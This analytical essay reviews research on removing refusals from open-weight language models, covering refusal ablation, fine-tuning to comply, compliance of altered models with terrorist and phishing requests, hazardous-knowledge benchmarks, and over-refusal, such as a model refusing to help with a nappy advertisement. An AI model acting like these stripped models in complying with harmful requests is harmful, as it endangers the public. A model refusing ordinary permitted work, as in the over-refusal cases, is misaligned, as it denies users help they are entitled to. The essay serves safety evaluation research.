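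Comparing scores from different test set-ups can also mislead. In the 2025 comparison, Young tested two altered copies of Zephyr, which scored 33.4 and 33.2 on the maths benchmark GSM8K, but had no score for the original. Hugging Face had published 12.7 for the original, also with five examples in the prompt. Differences in the testing software or in how it marked answers are a far more likely cause of this gap than the removal of refusals, since none of the nine properly matched comparisons shows a gain above 1.5 points.

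Differences in test setup can affect scores and be mistaken for effects of the alteration. Fafuła found that the altered Gemma 4 came with an outdated prompt-formatting file that garbled the instructions, so Fafuła discarded that run and repeated the test with the original model's file. An earlier pilot compared original and altered copies that had been compressed differently, and its main finding did not hold in the cleaner comparison.

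Developers of removal methods often publish a different measure, how far the altered model's predictions have moved on harmless prompts. They usually calculate it from only the first token of each answer. Across 56 altered models, Young found no correlation between this first-token measure and the change in capability. A measure that covered whole answers had a moderate correlation with the change in capability (−0.48), with larger shifts tending to accompany larger losses.

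### Why removal does not undo safety training

Comparing a released model with its altered copy can't measure the safety tax. Let N be the score the model would have had without safety tuning, and let Δ be the effect of safety tuning on the score, as in the first section. The released model scores N + Δ. Removing the refusals has an effect of its own, e, so the altered copy scores N + Δ + e. Subtracting one from the other gives:

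(N + Δ + e) − (N + Δ) = e

A safety-tuned model and a copy with its refusals removed both carry the effect of safety tuning, so comparing their scores doesn't measure that effect. For example, suppose safety tuning lowered a model's score from 75 to 70. If the altered copy also scores 70, the measured change is zero despite the five-point loss. The measured change would also be zero for a model that lost nothing to safety tuning and scored 75 both before and after its refusals were removed. Likewise, Yi's 18.8-point fall doesn't mean that safety tuning had improved its maths by that much.

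Comparing scores before and after refusals are removed would measure the capability lost to safety tuning only if the removal returned the model to the state it would have been in without safety examples. It probably doesn't. Training on safety examples adjusts parameters throughout the model, and suppressing refusals later doesn't restore any skill lost in the process. Suppressing refusals also removes something that safety training didn't create. Arditi and colleagues found that in four base models, the internal activity linked to refusal already distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, and they conclude that safety training makes use of this existing signal. A model that never had safety tuning would therefore still have a signal that is suppressed in the altered model.

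Some of what safety training taught may also survive the removal of refusals. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, the 2025 paper *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that a model can still internally represent a request as harmful when a manipulative prompt has stopped it from refusing. This result may not fully apply when refusals are removed by altering the model's parameters. *Minionese* also describes later work that found several refusal signals rather than one, which makes a complete reversal of safety training even less likely.

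Before-and-after scores are better suited to testing the narrower claim that the tendency to refuse holds back ability the model already has. If it did, scores should rise once the refusals are removed. In the 2024 tests, falls outnumbered rises by about two to one, and none of the 42 copies in Young's 2026 study gained more than 0.9 points on average. There is therefore little sign that the tendency to refuse holds back ability on ordinary questions about maths, general knowledge and programming. But on tests made up of questions that the original model refuses, a copy can score higher simply by answering.

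## Refusals, and answers to harmless questions that sound dangerous

Removing a model's refusals barely changes most of its general test scores but greatly changes which requests it will answer. The size of the second change depends on how researchers word the requests and what they count as a refusal. Counting refusals can also miss part of the effect, since a safety-tuned model might answer a harmless question about a sensitive subject but leave out useful detail.

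### Harmful requests

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) compared 20 altered models that anyone can download with five unaltered chat models. Each model received 50 unsafe requests on subjects such as fraud, misinformation and stereotypes. On average, the altered models complied at least partly with 80.0% of the requests, compared with 19.2% for the unaltered models.

The study didn't test an original for every altered model, so part of the gap could come from the choice of models. One unaltered model, a distilled DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters, complied with 39% of the requests, so the other four averaged about 14%. Still, the gap is too large for the choice of models to explain much of it. The gap was widest for requests for things like phishing scripts, where compliance rose from almost nothing to over 75%, and narrowest for requests for biased content.

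The choice of judge can also change such figures considerably. GPT-5 classified the responses, and on a sample of 300, its labels for whether the model had complied matched the author's in 99.7% of cases. Labels from Llama 3.3 70B matched the author's in only 68.3%.

The paper also concludes that removing safeguards doesn't have to reduce capability. Its main evidence is that only about 3% of the altered models' responses were errors or nonsense. This is weak evidence because a model can write fluently and still have lost a skill, as the altered Yi model did in maths.

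Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, tested Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and a copy with its refusals removed. Its benchmark measures how consistently a model refuses requests that a terrorist might make, giving more weight to the most serious subjects. The original scored 97 out of 100 and the copy scored about 3, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

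The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that all 13 refusal-removed models in the October 2026 test failed. But one complete answer about a mass-casualty subject was enough to fail a model, and about three in five of all the models tested failed. The fall from 97 to 3 is therefore more informative than the failures. The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) reports on a smaller test that summer, in which two refusal-removed models complied with 89% and 100% of requests, so some of these models still refuse occasionally.

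These scores measure compliance rather than capability. CBS News notes that the benchmark tests whether a model provides what the user asked for, without testing whether anyone could act on it. The scores also depend on who the user claims to be. Models gave a usable response just under 2% of the time to users who claimed to be terrorists and 16.9% of the time to those who claimed to be safety researchers.

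### Base models refuse too

*Base LLMs refuse too*, a post on the LessWrong forum, reports that base models refuse some harmful requests, although people often assume they refuse none. It tested Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B on 100 harmful requests. The base models refused 48% on average, and their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing at random.

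The test counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This misses refusals worded differently, which a base model is more likely to give. It can also count answers that aren't refusals, since Tech Against Terrorism found that some responses opened with a refusal or warning and then supplied everything the user had asked for. In one set of results that The National describes, 15% of responses did this and another 57% were refusals.

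A base model's refusals may come from its pretraining data. Commenters on the post pointed out that developers had filtered Gemma's pretraining text for unsafe material, and that Qwen's probably included synthetic and instruction data. Pretraining data may also include text written by ChatGPT. But LLaMA 1's pretraining text predates ChatGPT's release, and the model still refused about half of the harmful requests, often by claiming that it didn't understand or couldn't help. A model trained to continue text may simply have learned that people often reply this way.

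How often a base model refuses depends heavily on the wording around the request. One commenter reported that Pythia 12B, an older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests in a plain question-and-answer format, but all of them when the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite assistant. Any comparison between a base model and a chat model therefore depends partly on the prompt the researchers use.

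Other tests of base models also give very different rates. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) reports an attack success rate of 44% for an ordinary base model and 11% for one whose pretraining was designed for safety. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports 9.89% for its own ordinary base model on a different test, so an ordinary base model in one study can look about as safe as a specially trained one in another.

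Some apparent refusals are only failures to answer. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), an untuned model refused all 500 harmful prompts in Hausa, a West African language. Another model rated 96.2% of those refusals as low quality, and the untuned model was unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless prompts. The study attributes the untuned model's apparent safety largely to its weak Hausa. Tuning that improved such a model's Hausa could make it more capable and less safe without removing any safety behaviour.

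### How much chat models differ

Chat models that still have their safeguards also vary widely in safety. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 open-weight models from 13 families on five sets of harmful prompts and ranked them by their worst results under deliberate attempts to get past their refusals. OpenAI's gpt-oss, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Google's Gemma 3 were the safest families, while Seed-OSS, DeepSeek's distilled models and an older Mistral family were the most vulnerable.

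Ranking models by their worst-case behavior under attack can give a very different order from ranking them on plain requests. Seed-OSS 36B, for example, gave unsafe responses to 0.6% of prompts before one attack and 96.5% after it. Rankings also depend on the subject of the requests. The Anti-Defamation League, a US group that campaigns against antisemitism, tested 17 open-weight models, mainly on antisemitism and extremism. Microsoft's Phi-4 came first with 84 points out of 100 and Gemma 3 came last with 57, according to Jewish Insider's *ADL study finds leading AI models generate extremist content after antisemitic prompts* (2025). The score combined refusals with two other measures.

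Further training can also weaken refusals unintentionally. Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek's distilled models were consistently less safe than the models DeepSeek started from. Because such models already refuse less, altering one to remove its refusals may increase its compliance less than the same change to gpt-oss would.

### Measuring over-refusal

Refusing more isn't always safer. *Beyond Safe Data* describes a model, SafeLM, that refused to help design a nappy advertisement because it wouldn't assist with children's products. Hugging Face told CBS News that it used Chinese open-weight models to investigate an attack on its servers because advanced closed models had mistaken the work for an attack and refused.

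Two common tests, XSTest and OR-Bench, measure how often models wrongly refuse harmless prompts. Some of XSTest's harmless prompts use a word with two meanings, such as a question about how to "kill" (stop) a running Python program. Others use figurative language, or describe an act that would be harmful in another context or against another target. OR-Bench contains harmless prompts that sound toxic, on subjects such as privacy, violence and deception. Its OR-Bench-Hard subset contains the prompts closest to the line between harmless and harmful.

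On the harmless prompts, a lower refusal rate is better. But a model that answers everything gets a perfect score, so the result is only useful alongside a refusal rate for harmful requests. The tests also depend on someone's decision about what is harmless. One OR-Bench-Hard prompt is about the history of improvised weapons, including how people made them. The benchmark counts a refusal as a mistake, but some developers would consider it correct.

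Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared four official chat models with copies that had refusal removed, using 100 harmless prompts from each of XSTest, OR-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. They had GPT-4o translate the prompts from English into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. The table shows the percentage of prompts refused by the official model, then by the altered copy. The last column averages the five translated versions.

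| Model | XSTest, English | OR-Bench, English | OR-Bench-Hard, English | OR-Bench-Hard, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7 / 8 | 1 / 1 | 10 / 3 | 12.2 / 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9 / 7 | 1 / 0 | 12 / 1 | 23.4 / 1.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 22 / 0 | 42.0 / 0.0 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning | 11 / 2 | 3 / 0 | 17 / 0 | 14.2 / 0.4 |

In English, the official models refused almost none of the ordinary OR-Bench prompts, but between 10% and 22% of the hard ones. Gemma refused nearly twice as many hard prompts in the other languages as in English. It refused 53% of them in Vietnamese, so a user who asks about sensitive but harmless subjects in that language will notice the effect of its safety tuning far more often than an English speaker.

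The altered Llama copy refused about as many XSTest prompts as the original. It gave unsafe answers to 30.5% of harmful English prompts, compared with 66.0% to 83.8% for the other altered copies. Llama's safeguards were therefore only partly removed, so comparing its two versions will tend to understate the effect of refusals.

### Which answer is more helpful?

Yoon and colleagues also wanted to detect answers that comply but are less useful, so they had GPT-5 mini compare each official model's answers with those of its altered copy. They gave it each pair of answers twice, reversing the order the second time. They told it to choose the more helpful answer, to prefer one that covered more of the request, and not to reward refusals or moralising.

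They call the result the Safety Cost. For a language L, it is:

Cost(L) = P(the altered copy's answer is preferred, in language L)

In practice, this is the altered copy's win rate, measured only on prompts that are likely to trigger a model's safety behaviour. It differs from the safety tax, which is a fall in test scores. It also measures the effect of removing refusals from a finished model, which can differ from the effect of training with safety examples, as the previous section explained.

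The meaning of the Safety Cost depends on how ties are counted. If two models tie in 60 of 100 comparisons and win 20 each, the Safety Cost is 20% when only outright wins count, but 50% when each tie counts as half a win. Yoon and colleagues use a weighted scoring system from another benchmark, Arena-Hard, and treat the official model's win rate as 100% minus the Safety Cost. Ties must therefore be shared between the two models, so two equally helpful models would give a Safety Cost of 50%, not zero.

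The table averages the three sets of prompts. Qwen3 answered directly here, without writing out its reasoning first.

| Model | Safety Cost, English | Safety Cost, average of five other languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.1 | 50.7 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.4 | 39.4 | +10.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.5 | 36.8 | +19.3 |
| Qwen3 32B, direct | 57.4 | 47.1 | −10.3 |

Most of these scores are below 50%, so the judge usually preferred the official model. In English, the official Gemma won 82.5% of the time, even though the judge had instructions not to reward its refusals. The judge considered users better off with the official model, so calling the remaining 17.5% a "cost" wrongly suggests that they lost something overall.

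Yoon and colleagues conclude that people who use other languages consistently face a higher Safety Cost than English speakers. This is clearly true for Qwen2.5 and Gemma, but there is almost no difference on average for Llama, and the result is reversed for Qwen3. Even for Qwen2.5 and Gemma, the official model is still ahead on average in the other languages, though by less than in English.

### Refusals and missing detail

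Refusals explain much of the pattern on OR-Bench-Hard. Gemma's Safety Cost there was 30 points higher in Vietnamese than in English, and the gap between its two versions' refusal rates was 31 points wider. Refusals explain much less on the ordinary OR-Bench prompts. Qwen2.5's Safety Cost was 20.4 points higher in Vietnamese than in English, but its refusal gap was only four points wider. Refusals also couldn't account for some differences in Safety Cost on XSTest.

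To find out what else mattered, Yoon and colleagues took the pairs in which both models had complied and asked GPT-4.1 to label the judge's reasons for preferring one answer. The most common reasons were that the answer gave more practical help or covered more of the subject, which they group under "informativeness". Accuracy and clear organisation came next.

In one harmless example, the models explained how to test security cameras. The official Qwen2.5 listed 10 checks and the altered copy listed 14, including alarm connections and record keeping. The judge found no errors in either answer but slightly preferred the longer list. Safety tuning seems unlikely to make a model leave out such checks, and two answers from the same model could easily differ this much.

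The labels don't establish Yoon and colleagues' inference that safety tuning suppresses detail and factual precision, because each label gives the reason an answer won, whichever model wrote it. Since the official models won most of the comparisons, many of the labels probably describe strengths of their answers. The judge was also instructed to value specific answers and look for missing information, so informativeness is a likely reason for almost any preference. A better test would count how often each model won on informativeness.

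### Longer answers and human raters

A judge that scores answers on detail may rate longer ones higher. The next table shows the median length of the altered copy's answer divided by the official model's, so a value below 1 means the copy's answer was usually shorter. The last column recalculates the difference in Safety Cost between English and the other languages, using only pairs of answers similar in length.

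| Model | Relative length, English | Relative length, other languages | Difference in Safety Cost, similar lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 0.99 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.81 | 0.90 | +8.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.71 | 1.01 | +13.3 |
| Qwen3 32B, direct | 1.26 | 1.19 | −5.9 |

Yoon and colleagues point out that the altered Gemma and Qwen2.5 copies don't write especially long answers outside English. But the copies write shorter answers in English, which could explain why they lose more often there. In English, the four models rank in the same order by relative length as by Safety Cost. The models whose relative length rises most between English and the other languages also have the largest rises in Safety Cost.

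This doesn't prove that the judge rewards length itself, since more informative answers usually need more words, and there are only four models. Comparing only pairs of similar length removes about 30% of the difference for Gemma and Qwen2.5. However, a pair counts as similar if the altered answer is 0.67 to 1.5 times as long as the official one, which includes even Gemma's typical English pair, at 0.71. Length could therefore explain more than 30% of the difference.

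The judge does agree fairly well with people. One native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese chose the better answer, or a tie, in about 100 pairs. Yoon and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The English speaker agreed with the judge on 77.6% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.66, which implies that they would have agreed on about 35% of pairs by chance. Kappa was 0.63 for Korean and 0.65 for Chinese.

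Most disagreements between the human rater and the judge were about whether to call a tie, and they chose opposite winners in only 20 of 292 pairs. A second judge, GPT-5.2, gave similar results, as did judging the answers after translating them back into English. The preferences are therefore unlikely to be a quirk of GPT-5 mini. But people may favour longer answers too, and nobody checked the Arabic, Thai or Vietnamese judgements against human ones. With only one rater per language, we also can't tell how often two people would have agreed.

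### General ability in several languages

The alteration itself may have made some copies less helpful. Yoon and colleagues checked for this with P-MMEval, a set of multilingual tests unrelated to safety. The averages below cover ten languages and five tests, including ones of general knowledge, logic and following precise instructions.

| Model | Official | Altered | Change | Change on HellaSwag | Change on school maths (not in average) |
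|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.9 | 68.5 | −0.4 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.5 | 68.6 | −0.9 | −3.3 | −0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.0 | 62.2 | −3.8 | −7.5 | −3.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.2 | 65.5 | −3.7 | −7.5 | −1.7 |

All four altered copies did slightly or moderately worse than the official models. Since the safety-tuned models scored higher, the caption to the paper's breakdown by language has it backwards when it attributes these gaps to "safety alignment". The results fit the general finding that removing refusals usually lowers performance only a little, with larger losses for some models. They also undermine the argument that the altered copies accurately represent models without safety tuning. Damage from removing refusals may explain some of the altered Gemma's poor performance against the original.

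The check was mainly meant to show whether the damage differed between languages, which could create a false difference in Safety Cost. Gemma's altered copy lost 2.5 points in English and an average of 3.9 in other languages. This should have made the copy less competitive outside English, so it can't explain why the Safety Cost was higher there. Qwen2.5's copy lost 2.5 points in English and an average of 0.8 in the other five languages, so uneven damage could explain part of its 10.9-point difference in Safety Cost.

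Yoon and colleagues repeated the comparison on 300 ordinary instructions that shouldn't trigger safety behaviour. The difference between English and the other languages fell from 19.3 points to 6.2 for Gemma and disappeared for Qwen2.5. This suggests that most of the difference is specific to prompts that sound dangerous. But the second experiment also left out an instruction to "be concise and accurate". If the altered copies followed that instruction more strictly in English, leaving it out could also have reduced the difference.

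These results are published only as differences from English, and only for two of the four models. The Safety Costs themselves would be more useful here, because they would show whether the official model or the altered copy gives better answers to ordinary questions.

### A matched pair trained from Qwen3 8B

To avoid relying on altered models, Yoon and colleagues trained two versions of the Qwen3 8B base model. Both learned from the same 60,000 general examples, spread evenly over the six languages. One version also learned from 20,000 more general examples in the same mix of languages, while the other learned from 20,000 English safety examples chosen to follow Olmo 3's published recipe. Each version saw its 80,000 examples once, mixed together.

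The over-refusal tests were XSTest, OR-Bench-Hard and FalseReject, with 100 prompts from each in every language. Korean is missing because the small models often wrote broken Korean. The Safety Cost is now the win rate of the model trained without safety examples.

| Language | Safety Cost, matched 8B pair | Safety Cost, released Qwen3 32B and altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57.9 | 57.4 |
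| Chinese | 41.5 | 55.6 |
| Vietnamese | 43.8 | 47.0 |
| Arabic | 41.4 | 44.1 |
| Thai | 39.5 | 45.0 |
| Average without English | 41.6 | 47.9 |

According to the judge, the safety examples made the model's English answers less helpful. With 300 comparisons, sampling error is at most about three points, so 57.9% is probably a real departure from 50%. Unlike the comparisons with altered copies, this result can't come from damage caused by removing refusals. However, each model came from a single training run. The result also comes without refusal rates or general test scores, so we can't tell whether the English model refused more often, gave less useful answers or lost some general ability.

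English has the highest Safety Cost in both columns, the reverse of the study's main finding. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to safety behaviour that is barely active outside English in the Qwen3 family. A model that doesn't recognise a sensitive-sounding prompt in Thai won't refuse it or hold back detail, so its users lose less useful information but also get less protection. They suggest that Chinese is different in the released model because Alibaba put more effort into Chinese safety training.

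The explanation is plausible for the matched pair, because all the added safety examples were in English, but it is less convincing for the released model. On a set of harmful prompts, the official Qwen3 gave unsafe answers to 6.7% in English and an average of 7.0% in the other five languages, while the altered copy gave them to 78.7% and 76.6%. Qwen3's safety tuning therefore prevented almost as many unsafe answers in the other languages as in English. The tuning might still have less effect on borderline prompts in other languages, but the refusal rates on OR-Bench-Hard differ only slightly, at 17% in English and 14.2% elsewhere.

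The model with safety examples won about 58% of the comparisons in the matched pair, so a lack of effect outside English also can't fully explain the scores. Without any effect, the two models would be about equally helpful and score close to 50%. The model with safety examples also had fewer examples in those other languages, since the other model's extra 20,000 included all of them. The safety examples may have taught it to write fuller answers than the general examples did, and it could have kept doing so in other languages. Comparing the lengths of the two models' answers would be a simple first check.

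## Biology, chemistry and cyber tests of models without safeguards

A low score on tests of hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity can reflect refusals as well as missing knowledge. If safety tuning removed the knowledge, a copy of the model without refusals would answer the questions but still lack that knowledge, whereas it would have all the original's knowledge if the tuning only taught the model to refuse.

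The difference matters most for open-weight models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that these models' safeguards are much easier to remove than those of closed models, although many users have neither the skill nor the motive to remove them.

### The Safety Gap study

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at the research non-profit FAR.AI tested 11 Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 chat models, ranging from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. They tested each model as released and again after removing its safeguards using two methods: fine-tuning the model to comply, and refusal ablation, which suppresses refusals without further training.

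The researchers measured knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but cover knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. To measure compliance, they used 1,111 openly harmful requests written by a language model, and a second model judged whether each response complied. They also had a model rate the quality of answers to 100 harmless trivia questions.

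Dombrowski and colleagues used probabilities instead of written replies to score models, so that refusals wouldn't count as wrong answers. Before a model writes anything, it assigns a probability to every token that could come first. The researchers compared the probabilities of the four answer letters and took the highest as the model's choice. For example, if a model gave 90% to a word that opens a refusal, 6% to C, 2% to B, and 1% each to A and D, it would probably refuse in writing, but the researchers would record its answer as C.

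With this scoring, a refusal can't hide a model's knowledge, though models rarely refuse WMDP questions anyway. However, the model must answer immediately, so the method would underrate a reasoning model that needs to work through a problem first.

The study combines the two measurements into one estimate:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

The safety gap is this estimate after safeguards are removed minus the estimate before. Suppose a model answers 70% of the knowledge questions correctly both times, but its compliance rises from 5% to 95%. The estimate then rises from 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035 to 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665, a gap of 0.63 that comes entirely from the change in compliance.

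Each cell in the next table gives the biology results for the released model, the copy after refusal ablation and the copy fine-tuned to comply, in that order. The estimates are calculated from the published scores. Dombrowski and colleagues couldn't produce a usable ablated copy of the largest Llama or the smallest Qwen.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Compliance (%) | Estimate | Answer quality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
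| Llama 3.2 1B | 57 / 56 / 57 | 2 / 67 / 58 | 0.01 / 0.38 / 0.33 | 80 / 81 / 58 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66 / 66 / 67 | 3 / 85 / 70 | 0.02 / 0.56 / 0.47 | 89 / 87 / 74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73 / 74 / 73 | 0 / 98 / 73 | 0.00 / 0.73 / 0.53 | 93 / 92 / 70 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83 / 82 / 82 | 39 / 100 / 81 | 0.32 / 0.82 / 0.66 | 96 / 95 / 85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82 / 82 / 82 | 18 / 99 / 78 | 0.15 / 0.81 / 0.64 | 97 / 98 / 84 |
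| Llama 3.1 405B | 85 / – / 85 | 3 / – / 80 | 0.03 / – / 0.68 | 97 / – / 92 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 51 / – / 45 | 74 / – / 51 | 0.38 / – / 0.23 | 69 / – / 55 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 67 / 65 / 67 | 75 / 92 / 79 | 0.50 / 0.60 / 0.53 | 87 / 82 / 69 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75 / 74 / 75 | 43 / 99 / 98 | 0.32 / 0.73 / 0.74 | 93 / 93 / 88 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81 / 81 / 82 | 20 / 100 / 95 | 0.16 / 0.81 / 0.78 | 95 / 94 / 88 |
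| Qwen2.5 72B | 84 / 84 / 84 | 21 / 98 / 92 | 0.18 / 0.82 / 0.77 | 97 / 97 / 89 |

Refusal ablation greatly changed the models' compliance but barely changed their knowledge of biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. Across the nine ablated models and three subjects, accuracy never changed by more than two points, and the average change was −0.2 points.

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that Meta's safety measures mainly reduce compliance without affecting dangerous capabilities. Comparing the models with and without safeguards can't prove this, since both versions went through safety tuning. However, Llama 3.1 405B answered 85% of the biology questions correctly with its safeguards in place, so safety tuning can't have lowered its score on this test by more than 15 points. The smaller models scored lower, so tuning could have reduced their scores by more.

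### Model size and answer quality

The study's main finding is that the safety gap widens as models get larger. This is broadly true, but the increase isn't steady. After refusal ablation, the gap is 0.73 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama but only 0.50 and 0.66 for the two 70-billion-parameter ones, because the larger models already complied more often before ablation. A small gap can therefore mean that the original safeguards were weak. Qwen2.5 1.5B has a gap of 0.10 after ablation because the released version already complied with three-quarters of the biology requests.

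Greater knowledge also explains only part of the increase with model size. The estimate after ablation rises by 0.35 from the 1-billion- to the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. About half of that rise comes from higher accuracy. The rest comes from higher compliance, because ablation worked less thoroughly on the smaller model.

According to the published scores, fine-tuning the models to comply lowered the quality of their answers to trivia questions by 5 to 23 points, although the paper's text gives a range of 10 to 30. Refusal ablation changed quality by two points or less in eight models and lowered it by five in Qwen2.5 1.5B. With only 100 questions, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

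The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama kept its multiple-choice biology accuracy of 73%, but its answer quality fell from 93% to 70%. Multiple-choice scores don't measure answer quality. The estimate of dangerous capability doesn't include it either, so it may overstate how useful the fine-tuned copies would be.

In another test, the team fine-tuned the models on safe answers only, as a developer might when adapting a model for ordinary use. Compliance with harmful biology requests still rose in most models, reaching 86% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Accuracy on the cyber questions also fell by eight and nine points in the two largest Qwen models. Further training on harmless examples can therefore weaken both refusals and knowledge.

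### What the estimate can't show

A WMDP score of 50% doesn't mean that a model knows half the answers. Guessing among four options earns 25% on average, so a model that knew nothing but complied with everything would get an estimate of 0.25. One simple correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random:

k = (a − 0.25) / 0.75

Here a is the measured accuracy and k is the share of questions the model can answer without guessing. The correction lowers the smallest Llama's accuracy from 57% to about 43%, but the largest Llama's only from 85% to 80%. The raw scores therefore understate the larger model's advantage.

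A model that knows nothing can do better than random guessing. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. If such a model also complied with every request, its estimate would be 0.46, higher than the 0.38 for the smallest Llama after ablation.

Multiplying accuracy by compliance also assumes that the two are unrelated. If a model can correctly answer 70% of a set of dangerous questions and complies with 50% of them, the formula gives 35%. The share it would actually answer correctly could be anywhere from 20% to 50%, depending on how many of the questions it refuses are ones it could answer. At 95% compliance, the range narrows to between 65% and 70%.

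A bigger problem is that the accuracy figure comes from harmless multiple-choice questions, while the compliance figure comes from open-ended harmful requests. A model could recognise the right option on the first test and still give a useless answer on the second. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate may be too high if models are less capable of answering dangerous questions than harmless ones. They say that a direct test would pair realistic dangerous requests with expert answers, but that they know of no such test and that publishing one could be a security risk.

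Even correct written answers wouldn't establish practical ability, because laboratory work also requires equipment, manual skill and the ability to notice when a procedure has gone wrong. The estimate is best read as a warning that refusals hide what a model knows, not as the probability that the model could help someone cause harm.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Someone with enough money and expertise could go beyond removing refusals and train a model to be better at hazardous tasks. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to estimate how capable such a person could make it at these tasks (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, though not enough to build a comparable model from scratch.

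Researchers compared the ordinary model with an "anti-refusal" version, trained to comply with unsafe requests, and with versions that had further training in biology or cybersecurity. The biology version was also trained to use a web browser more effectively. The difference between the ordinary and anti-refusal versions mostly reflects refusals, while any further gain in the biology version comes from the added training and browsing.

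The anti-refusal version refused almost no unsafe requests, and it scored about as well as before on benchmarks such as GPQA, the graduate-level science test. This agrees with the results for Llama and Qwen, although here the team used reinforcement learning to remove refusals.

Refusals lowered scores most on a set of long-form questions about biological threats. The ordinary model scored about 0% because it always refused. After biology training, the model scored higher than experts, who scored about 20%.

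The study's other three biology tests drew few refusals, so any gains on them must come mostly from training or browsing. The table compares the biology-trained gpt-oss with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that doesn't refuse, and with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking). The expert scores, included for reference, come from OpenAI's own tests with specialists.

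| Biology test | Expert score | Trained gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form threat questions | about 20% | Lower | Within noise of all three |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% | One point higher | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | Lower | Clearly above all three |

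OpenAI's model card instead gives o3 the highest score on tacit knowledge. The card reports results for the release version and the study used a slightly earlier one, which could explain a one-point reversal. None of the models reached the expert scores for tacit knowledge or for either type of protocol. The added biology training doesn't fully explain the clear lead on unpublished protocols, since the ordinary gpt-oss also outscored the three open models there.

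SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the biology-trained model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

The comparison with other open models favours gpt-oss, because Wallace and colleagues gave it extra training and a browser in their main tests but gave the competing models neither. They acknowledge that they therefore underestimated what the competing models could do in the worst case, although they did use prompts and repeated sampling to get past those models' refusals on the long-form questions. Without browsing, at least one other open model usually scored close to or above the ordinary gpt-oss.

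### Cybersecurity

Removing refusals from gpt-oss made no difference on the cyber tests, because the ordinary model never refused them. Wallace and colleagues gave the model extra training on 264 practice challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text, but its improvement on a separate set of professional-level challenges was within the margin of error. It scored three percentage points below o3 on that set, according to OpenAI's model card.

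The score counts a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds, which is a much easier standard to meet than success on a single attempt. Wallace and colleagues extended the trend from repeated attempts and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. On harder exercises in simulated computer networks, every model they tested scored zero unless it received hints.

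Browsing also helped little. The trained model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing found information that helped it make progress in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too early. These weaknesses would limit a model equally whether or not it refused requests.

OpenAI's advisory group concluded that the trained versions stayed below the company's "High" risk level in both subjects. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI was judging a model it wanted to release, but it asked outside experts to review the method and acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations. The result applies only to gpt-oss and the methods available in August 2025, and a stronger model or better training data could change the conclusion.

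### Filtering hazardous knowledge out of pretraining

Filtering the pretraining data and refusal training have different effects on capability, though people often call both "safeguards". Filtering, unlike refusal training, aims to keep a model from learning hazardous knowledge at all.

OpenAI tried a mild form of this with gpt-oss, filtering out some hazardous material and cutting several biology-related datasets by about half. To test the effect of the cut, Wallace and colleagues gave the same anti-refusal training to gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model whose biology data had not been cut in this way. The two models had similar general ability and scored similarly on biology. The cut therefore seems to have removed little of the tested knowledge, although the models may have differed in other ways.

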